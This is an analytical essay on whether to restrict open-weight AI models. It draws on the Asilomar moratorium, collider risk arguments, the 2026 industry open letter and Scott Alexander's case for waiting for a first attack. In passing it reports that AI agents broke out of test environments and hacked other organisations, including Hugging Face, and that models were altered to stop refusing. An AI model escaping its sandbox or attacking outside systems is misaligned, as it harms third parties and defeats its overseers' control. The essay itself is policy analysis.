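Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working on it when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that tumour genes from a virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he put off further work. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had inserted antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and the genes worked.

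In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would hold up worthwhile research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everybody observed it.

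In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most agreed that the research should resume. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommended matching containment to the estimated risk, starting with stricter standards and adjusting them as knowledge improved. It also recommended deferring a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The participants put much of their hope in bacteria weakened so that they could barely survive outside a laboratory.

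The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research, issued guidelines for it in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines initially bound NIH's own laboratories and those it funded, though other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed tougher laws, including a total moratorium, but Congress passed none.

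Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes how NIH then relaxed the rules. It issued a less restrictive version in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Johnson attributes these changes to a growing belief that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. A proposal to make the rules voluntary failed, however, and the April 1982 version remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

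People draw opposite lessons from Asilomar, which has become a legend invoked "in all these different ways", as a speaker told Michigan Public (2025) on the fiftieth anniversary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine. Berg thought that early caution had helped the technology succeed. The fears do seem to have been exaggerated, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and finding out required fairly little sacrifice, since the moratorium lasted about seven months. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria, which a permanent ban would have prevented.

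NIH's relaxation of its recombinant DNA rules is also evidence against the common worry that temporary restrictions on AI would become permanent. But NIH had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It paid for most of the research, the scientists themselves had asked for rules, and few of them had commercial rivals. Developers of open models compete for customers, and many of the strongest models come from China.

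The rules were also designed to prevent accidents, whereas the tail-risk argument is about people who intend harm. A weakened bacterium protects the public from a careless scientist, but a hostile one can use a different bacterium. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, but decided against it because a 1972 international treaty already covered such work. The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly violating it at the time.

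### Why physicists went ahead with the colliders

Physicists had to consider a larger disaster with a much lower probability. Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Others feared that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the planet.

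The main reason for proceeding was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, constantly hit the Moon and the stars without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can produce. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examine how well this reasoning held up. One analysis for the New York collider put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion a year. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so Earth's survival would look the same to us whether such disasters were impossible or we had been lucky. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

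In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded that black holes from the Geneva collider posed no significant risk. Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones, which would have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

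CERN switched on the collider in September 2008, and none of the feared disasters has happened. Skeptics of the danger from open models have no evidence as good as the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions that supported the case for the collider's safety. Their nearest equivalent is the absence of a catastrophic biological attack, but that record covers only decades and mostly predates capable AI.

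### When the reassuring argument might be wrong

Ord and his co-authors were not claiming that the collider was dangerous. Their complaint was that a figure such as one in a billion is the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

The first product is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that an argument implies a risk of one in a million, has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and would leave a risk of one in a thousand if it were. The total is

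**(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011**

or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is 11 times the original figure, and about nine tenths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. The strangelet analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to establish. Physicists have also made large mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had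 neglected a reaction in one of the materials.

The formula also applies to alarming estimates. The table compares a hypothetical skeptical argument, which puts the yearly risk from a release at 1 in a million, with an estimate of 1 in 300, which is roughly what Greenblatt's total implies.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
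| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 300 | 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 600 |
| 1 in 300 | 90% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,000 |

Allowing for a 10 per cent chance of error raises the skeptic's estimate a hundredfold, while allowing for a 90 per cent chance of error lowers Greenblatt's only tenfold. Believing that Greenblatt is probably wrong is therefore not enough to dismiss his estimate. A critic must be almost certain that he is wrong, or show that the remaining risk is worth accepting.

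Skeptics can fairly reply that the result depends on the third column, the risk if the skeptical argument is flawed, and that nobody knows this number. If it were only one in 100 million, the total would stay at about one in a million. Ord and colleagues concede that this number is the hardest to estimate. For the Geneva collider, they instead worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it was overconfident to assume such a low figure without further argument, and wanted more analysis before CERN relied on the safety report.

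This seems to bring back the charge that any technology could be banned, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Probing the Improbable* answers that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it and the risks cancel out. Open models are different because people can describe how one might help start a pandemic. They can also describe how one might help stop a pandemic, so a fair calculation has to include both.

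Another reply, from a discussion of AI risk in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that draws on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, is that the objection about tiny probabilities is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. But skeptics dispute those probabilities. A stronger point in the discussion is that governments must rely on rough expert judgement whenever they cannot avoid a choice, since doing nothing is one of the options.

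Several independent arguments are safer than one. The three arguments about black holes rely on different parts of physics, so if one is wrong the others may still hold. Skeptics about open models also have three arguments, about motive, practical barriers and policing. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in 1,000. But a sufficiently capable model could weaken two or three of them at once by supplying skill, replacing accomplices and making an attack look worth attempting, so the skeptics' combined case is less secure than this calculation implies.

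### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A technology might be dangerous enough to justify extreme measures. In a 2019 essay, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. He imagined physical laws under which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from common materials, so that controlling uranium would have protected nobody.

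Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity becomes much better at preventing individuals from doing harm and at cooperating across borders. He described an extreme form of prevention in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials intervene when software detects something suspicious. He did not recommend building such a system now and recognised that a tyrant could abuse it, but he thought a sufficiently vulnerable world might need something similar.

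Critics object that this reasoning could justify permanent mass surveillance to guard against an invention that may never exist. Sunstein's criticism applies here, since a worldwide police state is also a possible catastrophe and might be very hard to undo. Amodei's main concern, authoritarian governments with powerful AI, is a danger of this kind. The hypothesis also gives no way to identify a black ball in advance, so even if it is true, deciding whether a particular AI model is one still requires evidence about that model.

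Open weights complicate the objection. Controlling a few developers before release intrudes on far fewer people than watching everyone afterwards. If somebody published a catastrophic model, surveillance of individuals might be one of the few defences left. But closed models involve surveillance too, because their providers can read users' conversations, and a government trying to suppress weights people had already downloaded would have to search private computers.

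### How open weights differ from paper and search

Paper helps almost everyone who works with information and gives weapon-makers no special advantage. AI models gave novices a large advantage in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks but no clear one in Active Site's laboratory. Open weights therefore already provide more uplift than search for some tasks, but a ban would need evidence that this difference carries over to attacks.

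Restrictions on information can be unnecessary if there is a less burdensome control elsewhere. 1a3orn gives the example of uranium, and the nearest biological equivalent is screening DNA orders. 1a3orn also accepts that commercial laboratories that run experiments to order should check the instructions they receive, whether people or robots do the work. If such checks removed most of the danger, restricting weights would add little safety. Hacking has no comparable material to control, though defenders can repair software. Another option is to make the product itself less dangerous, as with the weakened bacteria of the 1970s. OpenAI tried this by cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training, with little apparent effect on the model's test scores.

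Banning paper or search would also sacrifice far more benefits than withholding one set of weights. The right comparison is between open and closed versions of the same model, because a closed model could still help researchers find a cancer drug. 1a3orn's example of faster cancer cures therefore overstates the loss from a restriction if scientists could use the closed version just as well. But closed access doesn't suit some hospitals and companies that need to keep data on their own machines, or researchers who want to study a model's internal workings. A provider can also refuse legitimate work or withdraw its service. 1a3orn warns against policy papers that dismiss such losses by pointing to alternatives that would do only 1 per cent of the good.

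The clearest difference is reversibility. A search company can remove a result, watch for suspicious queries or shut down a feature, so in this respect a search engine is more like a closed model than an open one. NIH could start with strict rules and relax them later because a laboratory can stop an experiment and destroy the bacteria. A developer can also start cautiously by offering a closed model, studying how people use it and then publishing the weights, but it loses that option if it publishes the weights first. The delay deprives some people of benefits, and its value depends on whether anyone uses the time to learn something.

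## The 2026 open letter and the proposal to wait for a first small attack

Many technology companies want the government to leave open-weight models alone until somebody demonstrates real harm. Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter on 24 July 2026 urging American policymakers not to prohibit these models. In August, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even people who fear AI-assisted terrorism should save their political influence until a first small attack or a wave of hacking occurs.

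### What the companies asked for

The first signatories, listed in Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Reflection, the developer of Beam. By 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy, more than 270 had signed, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison writes that Microsoft led the effort, and he sees the letter as an attempt to prevent limits imposed on open models in the name of safety (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

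The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model themselves. Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and competition lowers prices. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot control published weights and modified copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as good as the attackers', and they warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

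Hugging Face's use of open models to investigate the attack on its servers supports the first of these points, and an episode in June supports the second. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, as Khawam reports. Nobody could have done this to models that users had downloaded. Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

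However, the signatories discuss only attacks by hackers and never mention biological weapons. Their argument about defenders is weakest for biological weapons, because vaccines take much longer than software repairs.

They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want it to distinguish unlawful copying from ordinary distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They write that any protections should be "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they don't explain what would count as a demonstration. If a laboratory trial is enough, the government could act before anyone dies. Otherwise it would have to wait for an attack.

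Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, just as Anthropic has one in closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Self-interest explains less of the support from Google and OpenAI, whose main products are closed, though both also publish open models and may want fewer rules. Nvidia responded to the worry about misuse by saying that the risks are "not unique to open systems", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). That is true, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody can withdraw an open model.

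### Amodei's reply

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the matter.

Besides mandatory testing, he proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation. He spoke favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He said testing would have to include China to be effective, and that China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

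Amodei did not explain what should happen to an open model that fails testing. Its developer could add few lasting safeguards before trying again, so failure would often mean not publishing the model. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls Amodei's position ambiguous. Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. A testing rule with consequences for failure could therefore become a ban on the strongest open models, though the ban would depend on evidence about each model.

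The programmer who blogs as antirez replied to Amodei that open models are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading AI company, probably while its staff are testing a new model, as OpenAI's staff were when its agents attacked Hugging Face. He may be right about which danger comes first, but we can learn little from a company's accidents about what a terrorist could do with a downloaded model.

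### American policy since 2024

In July 2024, two years before the letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, also supported waiting. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Officials would collect evidence of growing danger and prepare to act on it, and they could act before an attack happened.

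President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can submit their most advanced models for review. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that a classified test of hacking ability will determine which models qualify, and that officials may not use the order to require licences or approval before release. On 4 August the White House told leading AI companies that it would not apply the tests to open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. By 13 October the administration had not published the framework, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

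The American government tests some open models after their release. In July its AI evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Such tests can inform decisions about later models, but they come too late to inform the decision to release the model tested.

Officials have also considered other measures. Axios reported that in July the administration was weighing sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had not responded to the allegations by adding Chinese developers of open models to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule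 in November to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips. The rule is closer to the first of Amodei's proposals than to a rule about publishing weights.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander calls himself neutral about open weights. He doubts they can last, but he values them as a way for people to own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He wants to know whether people who worry about AI should use their influence to push for a ban now.

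He argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one happens. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the attack on Hugging Face. Campaigning in advance therefore takes a lot of effort and usually fails, so it makes sense only if waiting for the first sign of trouble would be too late. He thinks AI takeover is such a case, because a superintelligent system would hide its plans until it was sure of winning. But he thinks criminals and terrorists will reveal the danger sooner.

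Alexander expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage, some lawsuits and then a ban, long before the internet collapses. For bioterrorism, he points to the record of failed attacks and says that traditional agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. He is confident that the government would then panic and "ban everything". He admits that accepting such deaths sounds callous, but he thinks a fight with the many supporters of open models would fail anyway.

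The step from one death to two is less secure than it looks. Aum's anthrax killed nobody, so doubling its death toll would have changed nothing. A somewhat better adviser might have doubled the cult's chance of making a working weapon, but if that chance was tiny, the most likely result would still have been another failure that nobody noticed. Such an improvement becomes visible only over many attempts. An attacker also can't reliably keep an outbreak of a contagious virus small. Many attempts to make such a virus would fail, but an outbreak that took hold would not stop at two deaths just because the attacker's model was only slightly better than the last.

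Alexander's expectation is more convincing for terrorism in general. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, small AI-assisted attacks with guns, bombs and malicious software should come before large ones. The small attacks would be evidence that terrorists use AI, but not that a model can help someone start a pandemic.

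### The chance of getting no warning

Alexander himself says the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack after AI can double an attack's effect but before it can multiply that effect a thousandfold. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that even if it doesn't, hacking alone should get people's attention.

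A standard formula for random events shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that small AI-assisted biological attacks occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, and that the capability for a catastrophic attack arrives *T* years after the capability for a small one. The chance that no small attack happens in between is

**e^(−λT)**

If small attacks happen once every five years on average and the gap is one year, this is e^−0.2, or about 82 per cent. If they happen twice a year, it is e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

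| Average rate of small attacks | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| One a year | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| Two a year | 37% | 14% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows how long the effect would take to grow from twofold to thousandfold, which is about nine more doublings. If it doubled every four months, that would take three years, and Alexander's plan would work well as long as there were one or two attacks a year. If it doubled every six weeks, that would take about one year. The effect might also jump, for instance if a new model fixed the last error in a long procedure.

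The historical rate suggests that a warning attack may not come in time. Olvera counts the anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, or roughly one in 40 years. If AI made such attacks ten times as frequent, the chance of none during a one-year gap would still be 78 per cent. That chance would fall to 5 per cent only if there were three attacks a year, about 120 times the past rate. Attacks that kill nobody and plots that police stop are more common, so a warning is more likely if they count, but Alexander's prediction of panic depends on someone dying.

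These percentages don't measure the chance of a catastrophe. If people attempt biological attacks only once in five years, the first attempt after the dangerous capability arrives will come five years later on average, and it may fail. So when attackers are rare, a catastrophe is less likely in any given year, but any catastrophe that does happen is more likely to come without warning. Skeptics who rely on attackers being rare can't also count on a small attack to warn us.

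### What a warning might look like

The Belfer Center paper on the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, published on 15 October 2026, ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are similar to those in some laws on advanced AI. Casper expects the first such attack to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, and to rely on either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. He thinks the risk is credible within a year or two, if not already, though he is less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less public research.

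An attack of that size would be hard to ignore, but it is much larger than Alexander's anthrax mailing with two deaths. Even the 2001 letters, which killed or sickened 22 people, would fall short of that size on casualties alone. The public might also draw the wrong lesson. If the attacker used a badly guarded closed model, legislators might tighten the rules for closed models and leave open ones alone.

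Smaller attacks involving AI have already happened. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three from 2025: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland, and a homemade bomb that a man allegedly threw onto New York subway tracks. All three suspects had reportedly used generative AI, but GNET says the AI's specific impact is difficult to determine. An investigator may find a suspect's conversations with a chatbot and still not know whether he could have carried out the attack without it. If the suspect ran an open model on his own computer, there may be no record of the conversations.

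Terrorist groups can use AI for years before outsiders learn of it. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, draws on a researcher's interviews in 2025 and 2026 with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The researcher reports that the group has used leading AI models since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and weaponise drones. If these accounts are right, AI has helped one of the world's deadliest groups without causing the panic Alexander predicts. The researcher adds that no such case has yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear.

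India may have had a biological warning as well. Casper cites an Indian case in which plotters consulted AI models about making substances such as ricin. He connects it with the Red Fort explosion, though Gujarat's anti-terrorism squad found no link between the explosion and the ricin case it investigated. This confusion shows that a first warning can be unclear. The ricin plot also killed nobody, and a plot involving poison may not make people fear pandemics.

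The calculation can include unrecognised attacks. If there are two attacks a year on average but investigators recognise only half of them as AI-assisted, the rate of recognised attacks falls to one a year, and the chance of a year without one rises from 14 to 37 per cent. If the government then needs six months to agree on a response, only a recognised attack in the first half of the year gives it enough time. The chance that no recognised attack comes early enough is e^−0.5, or 61 per cent.

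### Whether hacking would be warning enough

Alexander's second reply seems stronger at first, because hacking is so common that some warning is almost certain. Casper expects open models to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, so Alexander's prediction may soon be tested.

The government's response is harder to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. These incidents added urgency to the White House's testing programme, but officials still exempted open models from it in August. This is only weak evidence against Alexander, since the models were closed and nobody had used an open one for a crime of that size. But the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is also hard to reconcile with his view of politics, because it shows that officials will sometimes restrict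 a model within days of its release without waiting for a disaster.

More recent evidence is mixed. On 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked for them, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Monitoring is supposed to provide this kind of warning, before anyone is hurt. But the finding concerns closed services, and a plan that looks viable on paper may not work. The finding also weakens the case for treating open models as a separate danger, at least for conventional attacks, because closed models gave similar help.

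A wave of hacking could also lead to measures that do nothing to reduce biological risks. The natural response is faster patching and better network security, and supporters of open models would argue, with some justification, that defenders need open models for both. A government could do all this and still allow the release of a model that helps someone make a biological virus.

### What a government could do afterwards

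If the government banned open-weight models after a first small attack, the ban would stop further progress, but the published models would remain available. The best of them might by then be considerably more capable than the one that doubled the effect of that attack. Kaplan found that American jihadist plots lasted about nine months on average. An attacker who downloads a model in January might strike in October, investigators might establish the model's role the following spring, and legislators might act that summer. By then developers would have had about 18 months to publish better models.

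Commerce needed only a letter to shut off Fable 5. Officials could order platforms to remove open-weight files, which would inconvenience casual users. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face already turns up 15,000 models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests, and anyone could have copied them. An American ban also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest models, so the first attack would have to alarm Beijing as well as Washington.

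Other responses would still work against published models, including stricter screening of DNA orders, closer monitoring of disease outbreaks and faster software repairs. But these take time to organise and would be useful without an attack, so they are a poor reason to wait for one.

Waiting is also risky for people who support open models. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed rules, including compulsory surveillance and restrictions on distributing models. A frightened legislature is unlikely to distinguish carefully between dangerous models and harmless ones. Companies that want to keep most open models legal might therefore do better with a narrow testing rule adopted before an attack.

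Alexander's position allows for such a rule, because he accepts policies that incidentally restrict open weights if they are good for other reasons. A test before release can provide the warning he wants without any deaths, if it measures something relevant to an attack and the developer would hold the model back if the result was bad. A test made up only of questions would be much less reliable, as the gap between virology scores and laboratory results in 2025 showed. Yet the White House has exempted open-weight models from the government's own programme of tests before release, even though they are the only models a developer cannot withdraw once they are released.
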